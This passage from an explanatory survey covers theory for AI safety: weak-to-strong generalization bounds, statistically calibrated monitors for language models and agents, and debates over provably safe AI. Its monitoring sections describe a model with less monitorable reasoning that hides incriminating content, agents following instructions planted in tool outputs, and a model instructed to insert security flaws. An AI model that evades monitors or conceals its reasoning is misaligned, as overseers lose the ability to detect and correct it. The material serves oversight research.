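- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's, over all inputs and not only the training examples.

Under these conditions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

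If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.06, the student's error is at most 0.14.

In the proof, each function is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the functions. The teacher W lies outside the student's set, the truth T lies inside it, and training takes the student to S, the point of the set closest to W.

1. Take a small step from S towards T. Because the set is convex, this step stays inside it.
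2. No point of the set is closer to W than S is, so the step can't reduce the distance to W. The angle at S between the directions to W and T must therefore be at least 90 degrees. With a sharper angle, a small enough step would bring the student closer to W.
3. In a triangle with such an angle, Pythagoras's theorem becomes an inequality: |WT|² ≥ |WS|² + |ST|².
4. With the numbers above, 0.20 ≥ 0.06 + |ST|², so the student's squared distance from the truth is at most 0.14.

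When the student trains an unrestricted linear layer, its set is flat and has no edges, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the student's error is exactly 0.14.

The misfit is the part of the teacher's function that the student can't express. Since the student can express the truth, that part must be error, and losing it makes the student more accurate. The remaining 0.14 is error that the student copies. If the student could express the teacher's function exactly, the misfit would be zero and the theorem would not guarantee any improvement. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the student can express the truth but not all of the teacher's mistakes, which is a strange assumption to make about a much more powerful model.

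### When the assumptions fail

If the student can't express the truth exactly, its disagreement with the teacher may mean that the student is wrong. Charikar and colleagues showed this by swapping the models, so that a strong teacher labelled data for a weak student. The misfit between them then matched the student's loss in accuracy instead of its gain.

They also proved a version of the bound for a student whose best possible error is ε, which adds a term that grows with √ε. If ε is 0.01 in the example above, the explicit terms in their proof can raise the limit from 0.14 to about 0.35, which is worse than the teacher's error of 0.20. The student may still do better than the teacher, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Training on a finite sample of n examples adds terms that shrink only as n^(-1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as much data.

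Without convexity, the function closest to the teacher can lie in a direction away from the truth. Suppose the teacher is at 0 on a line and the student can learn only two functions, the truth at 0.4 and another at −0.3. The student picks the one at −0.3 because it is closer to the teacher. The teacher's error is 0.4², or 0.16, and the misfit is 0.3², or 0.09, so the formula would limit the student's error to 0.07, but the actual error is 0.7², or 0.49.

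When all of a network's weights are trained, the set of functions it can represent is generally nonconvex. Charikar and colleagues tested a mildly nonconvex case by adding a nonlinear function after the student's linear layer, and the gain still closely tracked the misfit. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) proved a related result for students that average the outputs of k models, up to an error term that vanishes as k grows.

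The original theorem also doesn't cover classification, which most of the language experiments use. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended it to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, if the student's set is convex. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) develops a similar extension. These results bound the loss on the predicted probabilities, but a model can lower that loss without getting more answers right.

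### How well misfit predicts the gain

Charikar and colleagues tested the bound on modest-sized language models. A BERT model with 110 million parameters learned to score school essays from the labels of smaller BERT models, and a French model with 335 million parameters learned to rate reviews of public services. In both cases, they trained only the last layer. The students' gains largely followed the misfit.

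The exact inequality did not hold in the paper's experiments on predicting the properties of molecules. For all 24 combinations of teacher and dataset, the student's average error was higher than the teacher's average error minus the average misfit. In five of them, that difference was negative, which a squared error can't be. Evidently the conditions of the simple theorem didn't hold and the extra terms were large.

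The formula was more useful for choosing a teacher. On two of the three molecular datasets, the teacher with the smallest difference between error and misfit produced the best student. On the third, that teacher's student had an error of 5.00, compared with 3.84 for the best student. This use still requires some correct labels, because the formula includes the teacher's true error.

### Neighbours with correct labels

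*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses the structure of the data to explain how a student can outperform its weak supervisor. The theory, which applies directly to classification, assumes that wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. A student that copies a wrong label would therefore get many of that input's neighbours wrong too.

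The condition on the data is called expansion. It requires that, for some constant c, the neighbours of any large enough share of the wrongly labelled inputs make up more than c times that share of the correctly labelled ones. Suppose a teacher labels 10% of positive reviews as negative, and c is 0.5. The neighbours of half of these mistakes then make up more than 25% of the correctly labelled positive reviews. A student that copies that half and always gives neighbours the same label will call those reviews negative too, so it disagrees with the teacher on more than 22% of all positive reviews. A student that gets every positive review right disagrees on only 10%, so training to match the teacher favours the correct answers.

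Whether this works depends on the student's representation. In an example from Lang and colleagues, the teacher is a simple rule that labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and reviews containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves the rest unlabeled. A student that only weighs individual words can match these labels perfectly by using the same two words, and learns nothing more. A linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model corrected some of the teacher's errors and did reasonably well on reviews with neither word.

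Earlier theories of this kind required the student to treat every neighbour alike, while Lang and colleagues require this only on average. They prove that expansion can in principle be checked on a finite sample and find evidence for it on real data, though they describe their experiments as limited in scope. The check must separate right labels from wrong ones, so it too requires some correct labels.

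### What the teacher's representation misses

Xue and colleagues object that Lang and colleagues attribute every correction to the student's failure to fit wrong labels. Large networks can often fit all their training labels, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new inputs. The theory from Xue and colleagues applies whether or not the student fits the wrong labels. It compares the main directions of the supervisor's and student's representations, and assumes that a linear layer is trained on top of each.

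For a large sample, they prove that the average squared difference between the student and its ceiling is approximately

‖Pₛ(I − P_w)y‖² / n.

Here y lists the true answers for the n training examples. The matrix P_w roughly keeps the patterns in y that the teacher can express, so I − P_w keeps the ones the teacher misses. Of these, Pₛ keeps the ones the student could have learned. The student falls short of its ceiling by exactly this part. The rest of the teacher's error doesn't hurt the student's performance, even if the student memorises it.

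One of their examples has numbers that are easy to follow. The true answer y has mean 0 and variance 1.

1. The teacher sees only a noisy version of y. Its best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49ζ, where ζ is independent noise with variance 1.
2. The teacher's error has two parts. Underestimating y contributes 0.4², or 0.16, and the noise contributes 0.49², or 0.24, for a total of 0.40.
3. The student's representation contains y itself and a large number of random coordinates. It fits the teacher's labels almost perfectly by using the random coordinates to memorise the noise.
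4. On new inputs, these coordinates contribute almost nothing. The student predicts 0.6y, and its error is 0.16.

This agrees with the misfit bound. On new inputs, the teacher and student differ by 0.49ζ, so the misfit is 0.24 and the limit is 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. The misfit has to be measured on new inputs because it is close to zero on the training examples, which would wrongly suggest no gain.

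The theory also suggests a way to compare teachers without any correct labels, by measuring the size of the matrix Pₛ(I − P_w). Xue and colleagues tested this in three settings:

- 150 small transformers taught a larger one to predict properties of molecules.
- 22 embedding models taught a stronger embedding model to make simple moral judgements.
- 28 language models taught Qwen-7B in the repetition of the OpenAI experiment, with all of the student's weights trainable.

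The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in every setting, including the last, which is well outside the theorem's scope. In that setting it also worked for the smaller teachers, whose size predicted little. This is the best evidence so far that any of these theories applies to language models. But the measure only ranks teachers for a given student and doesn't bound the student's error. Researchers must also choose two of its parameters, and for Qwen-7B they had to approximate the representation with a rule of thumb.

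### Stopping before the student copies everything

Other explanations concern training time. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The teacher has a limited number of neurons and fits the truth as well as its size allows. The student is infinitely wide and trains on the teacher's answers.

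The student's error has two parts. The part from what it hasn't learned yet falls during training, while the part from the quirks of the teacher's random neurons grows. Stopping at the right moment keeps both small, but training forever brings the student's error back to the teacher's level. This resembles the peak and decline that Burns and colleagues observed.

Oliveira and Paquette prove that, if the true function has an average squared size of 1, the student's error can't be lower than the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.1 can at best produce a student with an error of 0.01. For some simple targets, a well-chosen stopping time reaches this limit, up to a constant factor. The example from Xue and colleagues follows the same rule, since 0.4² is 0.16. In both cases the student loses the teacher's noise but keeps its tendency to underestimate the true function.

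The result depends on formulas that approximate the random networks. For ReLU networks, Oliveira and Paquette assume without proof that the approximation becomes exact in high dimensions, though it closely matches their simulations. The right stopping time also depends on the target's complexity, which nobody would know in practice. If the target mixes simple and complex parts, each part may need a different stopping time.

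Real networks learn their features during training. Oh, Song and Yun addressed this in 2025 with a convolutional network as the student. According to Oliveira and Paquette, they also found that early stopping helps when data are abundant. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes a two-layer ReLU student trained by a linear teacher, using gradient descent on the full dataset. It tries to derive the difference between the two models' features from training instead of assuming it. Both analyses are closer to real training, but their networks are still far simpler than a language model.

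The student may not need any built-in advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher and no early stopping. In its first setting, both use linear regression and the student is trained on m labelled examples. The student's solution can use only m directions, too few to reproduce the teacher exactly. This theory and the others all require something to prevent a perfect copy, but they differ on what that is, and more than one could be right.

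### Errors the student keeps

A teacher's systematic errors do more damage than its random ones, as with judges in debate. If a teacher is right 80% of the time and errs at random, a student can learn the correct answer from the majority of similar examples. But if the teacher always misjudges one kind of input, more of its labels won't help.

Burns and colleagues tested this by making artificial labels with the same accuracy but different errors. In a simple setting, a student that could reproduce the teacher exactly barely improved on it. When they replaced the teacher's errors with random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another test, they added a sentence to each question giving the teacher's answer, which made copying trivial. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. Reinforcing the student's confidence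 raised the 0.2% to only about 5%.

People's errors are often systematic, and a model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting them. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had no similar practice imitating small models, so their results may be too optimistic. They also note that the pretraining data probably contained material similar to many of the test questions, which would make the right answers easier to elicit. The AlexNet experiment avoids the second problem because the student's vision model was pretrained without classification labels.

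Models of different strength tend to fail in similar ways. *CritICL* (2026) ranks types of mistakes by how often weak and strong language models make them. The weak and strong models' rankings had a correlation of 0.91 within the Qwen family and 0.88 within the Llama family. The paper studies prompting, not training on weak labels, and two models can make the same type of mistake on different questions. Still, the correlation is a reason not to treat a teacher's errors as independent noise.

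A student can also inherit poor calibration, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. If a teacher reports 95% confidence on answers that are right 70% of the time, a student that matches its probabilities learns the same overconfidence. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds that the teacher limits the student's calibration as well as its accuracy, and warns against training too long on weak labels.

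All of these theorems concern average error and assume a student that simply fits its labels, so they don't cover a student that chooses when to fail. Burns and colleagues' plan for using the method on more capable systems assumes that pretrained models have no long-term goals and so aren't already deceptive, an assumption they say still needs testing.

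## Monitors with statistical error bounds

A monitor checks a model after training. Developers can bound the monitor's error rate without understanding how the monitor or the model works. They run the monitor on cases with known answers and use the results to set its alarm threshold. The bound then holds for future cases, provided that they resemble the test cases in a precise sense.

### Setting the threshold

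Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced the standard method. Suppose a monitor gives every output of a language model a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold λ. The developers want it to miss at most 1% of harmful outputs. They proceed as follows:

1. Fix the model and the scoring method.
2. Collect n harmful outputs that played no part in building either of them. This is the calibration set.
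3. Define a loss for each case, with a maximum of B. Here a miss has a loss of 1 and an alarm has a loss of 0, so B = 1.
4. Calculate each case's loss Lᵢ(λ) at every possible threshold.
5. Choose the highest threshold at which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target. With 999 harmful outputs and a target of 1%, the monitor may miss nine of them, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 1%. The extra B stands for the next case, whose loss nobody knows yet, so the formula assumes the worst.

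The theorem states that the expected loss on the next case is at most α if the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, while cases that get steadily harder are not. The proof is short:

1. Imagine that we already knew the next case's loss, and chose the highest threshold at which all n + 1 cases had an average loss of at most α.
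2. By exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at this threshold is therefore their average, which is at most α.
3. The real procedure assumes the worst about the next case, so its threshold is at least as cautious.
4. A more cautious threshold never increases a loss, so the expected loss stays at or below α.

Step 4 fails for losses that can rise as the threshold falls. For example, if the developers added misses and false alarms into one loss, a lower threshold would reduce the misses but increase the false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for such losses, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. The developers can restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with the worst value it takes at any more cautious threshold, but the resulting threshold may be too cautious to be useful.

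The proof doesn't depend on how good the monitor is. A monitor that assigns scores at random can also miss just 1% of harmful outputs, but only by raising an alarm on about 99% of all outputs.

### How many cases a bound needs

Even if the monitor misses nothing in calibration, the formula requires 1/(n + 1) to be at most α, so a 1% bound needs at least 99 cases. With fewer, no threshold qualifies, and the developers have to use the most cautious setting, such as an alarm on every output.

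*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this bound is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future cases, so the true miss rate after any single calibration can exceed it. Suppose the developers draw 99 independent harmful outputs and set the threshold at the lowest score among them. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%, and the chance that it exceeds 3% is about 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw similar variation when they calibrated an image model to miss at most 10% of the pixels that show growths in the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded the target.

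Developers who need assurance about the calibration they have can ask for a high-probability bound. This keeps the error rate at or below α in all but a share δ of calibrations. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of cases as

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

The cases must be independent, because exchangeability alone isn't enough for this kind of bound. The table compares the two minimums, assuming no errors in calibration.

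| Target error rate | Cases for an average bound | Cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 29,956 |

The last figure comes from the same calculation as the earlier example of 3,000 clean tests. With zero misses in 30,000 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1 in 10,000. One miss would raise that limit to about 1.6 in 10,000.

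A bound on misses requires 30,000 labelled examples of the harm itself. ARC's work on estimating rare failures from a network's weights is partly an attempt to avoid this requirement. A bound on false alarms is much easier to obtain because it needs only harmless cases, but it gives no assurance about misses. Most of the published tests below concern false alarms.

### Monitoring answers as a model writes them

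In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) test a monitor that checks a language model's answer while the model is still generating it. A verifier, usually a second model, scores the answer after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They calibrate the threshold with either conformal risk control or a high-probability bound. Their main experiments limit the share of good answers that trigger an alarm at any step. They treat missed detections separately, with a similar method.

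In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the mathematics problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Both versions met their false alarm targets. When they caught a wrong answer, they did so about halfway through on average, earlier than more complex monitors based on repeated hypothesis tests.

The share of wrong answers the monitor caught depended on the verifier. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, a verifier trained to check mathematics caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong answers. A monitor that used Mistral's own confidence in its words as the score had the same guarantee but caught only about half. Results on harmful text were similar. A verifier trained for one dataset caught nearly all the harmful outputs in it, while the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% in another.

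### Turning probes into alarm rules for agents

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Researchers often rate probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Gao shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still work poorly as an alarm.

In one test, the probe had to predict whether an agent built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B would carry out instructions planted in a tool's output that it had read. Gao ran each case ten times and calibrated the thresholds at 95% confidence on 100 separate cases. One version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual runs, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe.

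The main version of the probe detected 2 of the 38 at the 5% setting and 20 at the 10% setting, but at 10% it also raised false alarms in 18.7% of the cases with a safe run. Gao calculates that this many false alarms would have only about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. Both sets came from one benchmark but used different tasks, which was apparently enough to make their distributions differ. The test was also small, with fewer unsafe cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had planned.

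A second agent benchmark had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration, too few to guarantee even a 10% limit on the false alarm rate. The procedure therefore set no usable threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention, because reporting a false alarm rate of zero would make it look like a success.

Probes did better at predicting whether a chatbot would refuse a request. Combined with information from the text, they detected 72% of refusals at the 5% setting and 78% at the 10% setting, and false alarms stayed within both limits. The text alone gave 61% and 74%. None of the four benchmarks reached the 80% that Gao had required.

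Developers also have to decide what counts as one case. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of ten independent attempts at a task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Counting individual steps can hide harm. If an agent leaks a private file in one of its 20 steps, only 5% of the steps are harmful, but the whole episode has failed.

In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) define the loss as any harm during an episode before the monitor stops the agent. They replayed 984 logged episodes for each of two agents. When they instead calibrated the monitor to limit the rate of harmful steps, it met its target, but in three of the four settings they report, about as many episodes ended in harm as without a monitor. Calibrating on whole episodes kept average harm within the target, but at strict targets the monitor stopped almost every episode. The labels come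 from an automatic record of harmful events that nobody has independently checked.

### A long-run bound for any sequence of cases

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop the assumption that future cases resemble past ones. Their method adjusts its own caution after every decision:

1. An AI agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score U. One option is always a safe baseline, such as doing nothing.
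2. Several weaker models, the overseers, also score each action. An action's penalty Δ is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's.
3. The system takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, so a larger λ makes it more cautious.
4. The system then observes the loss ℓ, between 0 and 1, and changes λ to λ + η(ℓ − α). Here α is the target and η is a step size.

With a target of 5%, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95η and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05η. Above some level λ̄, the penalty always outweighs the utility, so the system takes the baseline. The baseline causes no loss, so λ falls again and can never exceed λ̄ + η. Since every loss pushes λ up, this ceiling limits the total loss. If λ starts at λ₀, adding up the changes over T decisions gives

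average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T.

If λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the extra term is 11/T. With a 5% target, the bound is 16% after 100 decisions and about 5.1% after 10,000. The bound holds for every sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

The method needs a harmless baseline in every situation, and the overseers must score every other action differently from it. It also needs to observe the loss after each decision. Overman and Bayati prove that bounded delays and random errors in this feedback weaken the bound only slightly. They acknowledge that in many real settings the true outcome is rarely available, or the feedback comes from a judge that makes mistakes. If nobody notices a harmful action, the method treats it as a success and becomes less cautious.

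The test covered 300 software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, and for about half the problems it was told to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the patches. With a 5% target, the method chose a flawed patch for 5.0% of the problems and solved 14.3%. Always choosing the most basic patch solved 12.0% with no planted flaws, while always choosing the most thorough one solved 29.0% but chose a flawed patch 55.0% of the time. The method therefore met its target, but it solved only about half as many problems as always choosing the most thorough patch. It also received immediate feedback on whether each chosen patch had a flaw, which would not be available in a real deployment.

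Like other bounds on an average, this one allows failures to cluster. After 1,000 decisions without a loss, a 5% target still permits about 50 losses in a row. The average also includes every decision on which the system took the baseline, so a system that departs from the baseline in one case out of five, and does harm in half of those cases, has an average loss of only 10%. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions.

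### Targets that no calibration can meet

Developers often want a bound on the errors among the outputs they release, with the system withholding the rest. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies this for structured outputs, such as lists of names extracted from a text, database records and short answers. If the model's average error μ is above the target α, and errors range from 0 to 1, the system must withhold at least a share

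(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its outputs.

Suppose a model gets 240 of 1,000 outputs wrong and the target error rate for released outputs is 10%. If a monitor withholds 156 outputs, all of them wrong, it releases 844, of which 84 are wrong, or just under 10%. If it withholds only 155, the error rate is slightly above 10%. No monitor can do better than withholding only wrong outputs, so any monitor that meets the target must withhold at least 15.6% of outputs, even with more calibration data and tighter statistics.

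A real system needs to withhold more outputs, because its confidence score doesn't rank errors perfectly. If the score is unrelated to errors, withholding low-scoring outputs doesn't change the error rate of the rest, so the system can meet the target only by releasing nothing.

Kotte measured the average error of 0.24 in this example for a 72-billion-parameter model that extracted names. A 3-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.42 and would have to withhold at least 35.6% of its outputs. On one set of factual questions, five models had an average error of 0.80 and would have to withhold at least 78%. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the most effective of three statistical methods certified only 80 at strict targets.

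Yu and colleagues prove a related limit for monitors that see too little of an agent's history. Suppose 20% of episodes contain a harmful action, and the monitor receives the same scores in these as in the harmless ones. It then has to allow actions at the same rate in both. To keep harm to 2% of all episodes, it can allow at most 10% of actions, so it also blocks at least 90% of the harmless ones.

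### How a calibration expires

Exchangeability can fail because the cases change, because the model changes, or because the monitor itself affects what happens.

The expected loss can rise when new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration cases. If all cases are independent and the calibration cases come from one distribution, it rises by at most B times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. A distance of 0.01 could turn a 1% bound into a 2% bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general result that adds one such distance for every calibration case, which would make the bound useless here even with 99 cases. They also show how to correct for a shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that are more common in the new distribution, but nobody can know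 or estimate how much more common they are for kinds of harm that haven't occurred yet.

Kotte tested larger shifts by calibrating on one dataset and applying the threshold to another. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that updates the threshold after each output failed just as often, but this is weak evidence against updating because, according to the paper's formula, the method lowers the release threshold after an error when it should raise it. A separate monitor, which approved outputs only once it had enough evidence that the target was being met, gave no approvals in any of the 16 transfers.

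The theorem also covers only the model that produced the calibration data. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), a recent refinement of the method, explicitly holds the trained model fixed. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured what happens when developers update a model and keep the old probe. The study covered two language models, four kinds of probe and twelve updates.

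Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the technique. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests across all updates, compared with 8% for probes that predict refusals. Duan fixed all 111 damaged probes that needed repair by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without new labels. A formal error bound would still need labelled cases from the updated model.

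A monitor can also change the behaviour it measures. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, give the example of a bank whose lending rules affect how people spend, which then changes the data the bank uses to predict defaults. Their method starts at a completely safe threshold, collects new data there and moves to a less cautious threshold only if

measured loss + sampling error + τ × (size of the move) ≤ α.

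The last term allows for people's reaction to the new threshold. If the target is 10%, the measured loss is 4% and the sampling error is 2%, four percentage points remain for this term. With τ = 0.4, the threshold can move by at most 0.1.

The guarantee requires τ to be larger than the true strength of the reaction, which developers usually don't know and have to estimate. It also assumes that small changes in the threshold cause only small changes in the distribution of losses. That may be reasonable for a large population of borrowers, but it is much less certain for a single capable model that can recognise when it is being monitored, because its behaviour could change abruptly. Calibration cases that developers stage have a similar weakness, since real misbehaviour may not resemble them.

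OpenAI reported a similar change in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

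The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The company doesn't claim a formal error bound for its monitors. But if it had calibrated a miss rate on Sol's reasoning, these results would be a strong reason not to apply that rate to Astra. Establishing a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would then require about 30,000 new labelled cases of misbehaviour from Astra.

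## The dispute over guarantees for whole systems

The theorems so far concern parts of a system, such as a dictionary, a circuit, a debate or an alarm threshold. Developers and regulators also want to know whether a complete AI system will cause serious harm when it acts in the world. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can prove that it won't, and about what to do if nobody can.

### A proof about effects in the world

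Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the most ambitious programme. They want every advanced AI system to come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components, each of which can be weak or strong:

| Component | Purpose | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what an AI's output will do in the world | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model verified against the laws of physics |
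| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | Plain-language rules that another AI interprets | A formal text that covers everything people might want |
| Verifier | Establishes how well the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | A standard set of tests | A proof short enough for people to check |

The guarantee could be a proof that the AI never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Either way, the guarantee holds only relative to the world model.

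Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might become more aggressive once they get used to the car. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain planted behaviours. The paper also compares AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4%. This is good evidence for the value of theory, but bridge engineers don't face an intelligent opponent, and they rely on estimates with safety margins.

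In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). They want powerful deployed systems to consist of proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would run only this code. They expect that these systems will generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Neural networks would instead discover algorithms, which other tools would turn into ordinary code.

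Their argument that this is the only path relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that every statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. But a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to produce, as with brute-force proofs for even tiny transformers on long inputs. A proof may also be missing only because the axioms describe the system so loosely that they also fit an imaginary system that misbehaves, even though the real one doesn't.

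### Partial guarantees and specific suspicions

A second group of researchers tries to prove theorems about parts of the problem and expects to combine them with other evidence, as in UK AISI's safety case for debate. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the institute, pays for much work of this kind, usually with grants of up to £1 million. One of its advisers, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, thinks provable guarantees are appropriate where a solution must withstand optimisation pressure from a system that searches hard for ways around it.

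The fund announced its first 60 grants in 2026. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and its total funding has reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The projects range widely:

- The non-profit LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with both communicating in natural language so that people can follow the reasoning.
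- A group of economists is studying how rules, incentives and limits on an AI's memory affect its behaviour.
- Physicists at Stanford are testing a training algorithm designed to follow a known probability distribution, which could make the result of training easier to predict.

None of these projects promises a proof about a whole system, though the third could help narrow the gap between theorems about training and actual training runs. The first two positions also overlap, since Yoshua Bengio co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, advises the Alignment Project and founded LawZero.

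The third position is to give up on proving that a model is safe. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model added a security flaw to important monitoring code, investigators would want to know whether it was scheming or confused, because the two call for very different responses. They could form hypotheses about this one action, change the model's inputs or internals, and check which hypothesis predicts the result. To exonerate the model in general, they would have to rule out every harmful mechanism it could contain.

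The team considers interpretability good for qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision, so it avoids plans that need high-confidence explanations. Some interpretability researchers are more pessimistic and expect that no method, whether it examines a model's internals or its behaviour, will be highly reliable against a superintelligent system. Even an explanation that covers 99.9% of a network could miss a dangerous mechanism in the rest.

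The results on SAEs and compact proofs support this caution, since SAEs on real models don't meet the conditions of the recovery theorems and the bounds for whole language models are vacuous. But an investigation can't start until someone notices something suspicious, and if the first bad action causes irreversible harm, explaining it afterwards is too late. The team therefore also works on monitors that need little compute and could stop such an action.

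Dalrymple and colleagues could accept everything the DeepMind team says about interpretability, because their own approach doesn't require anyone to understand the network. The verifier can check the network's outputs instead. The dispute is therefore mainly about the specification and the world model.

### Whether anyone can specify harm

The examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* show how quickly specifications become harder to write. For an AI that translates programs from C to Rust, the new program must behave the same as the old one and contain no security flaws from a given list. Programmers can write much of this formally. For a medical agent, the specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatments, which restates the goal without formalising it.

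Dalrymple and colleagues themselves discuss the difficulty of specifying harm. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also use a measurable substitute for harm, but a capable system may find actions that score well on the substitute but are still harmful. Learning the specification from human choices has a problem like that of SAE dictionaries, because most data, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different reward functions.

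The main defence of the programme is to specify less. Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that nobody should expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, because predicting whether a virus is dangerous would mean simulating a whole human body. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers with a narrower test:

1. List every protein that the virus's genes code for.
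2. List every protein on the outer membranes of human cells.
3. Model each pair within a tiny patch of membrane, and check whether the viral protein could help the virus enter the cell.
4. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect people. Otherwise, treat the sequence as potentially dangerous.

This test is deliberately too strict and would also flag some useful gene therapies. According to the post, the larger defence system based on this test is too hard for current technology. Still, the example answers Dickson's claim that only a full simulation would do. It also shows the limits of a narrow specification, since a test for entry into human cells could miss a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin or for a virus that kills crops.

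The post's larger concession is that the approach suits chatbots poorly, because conversation is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. The post describes electrical grids, supply chains and some research processes as more suitable. The programme could therefore protect important infrastructure from AI systems without showing that chatbots are safe.

### Whether a world model can be accurate enough

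Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the landing computer of NASA's Perseverance rover, but it covered only the logic of the software. It gave no assurance that the descent to Mars would succeed, or even that the computer's transistors would work.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every proof is relative to a model but argues that the model can be a sound overapproximation instead of an exact description, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and possibly more. For example, suppose an AI controls a tank whose temperature must never exceed 100 degrees. The world model's only constraint is that the temperature rises by at most 5 degrees per step, whatever the AI does. A simple backup controller can stop the rise but needs one step to take effect.

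1. At 90 degrees or below, the AI may act. The temperature is then at most 95.
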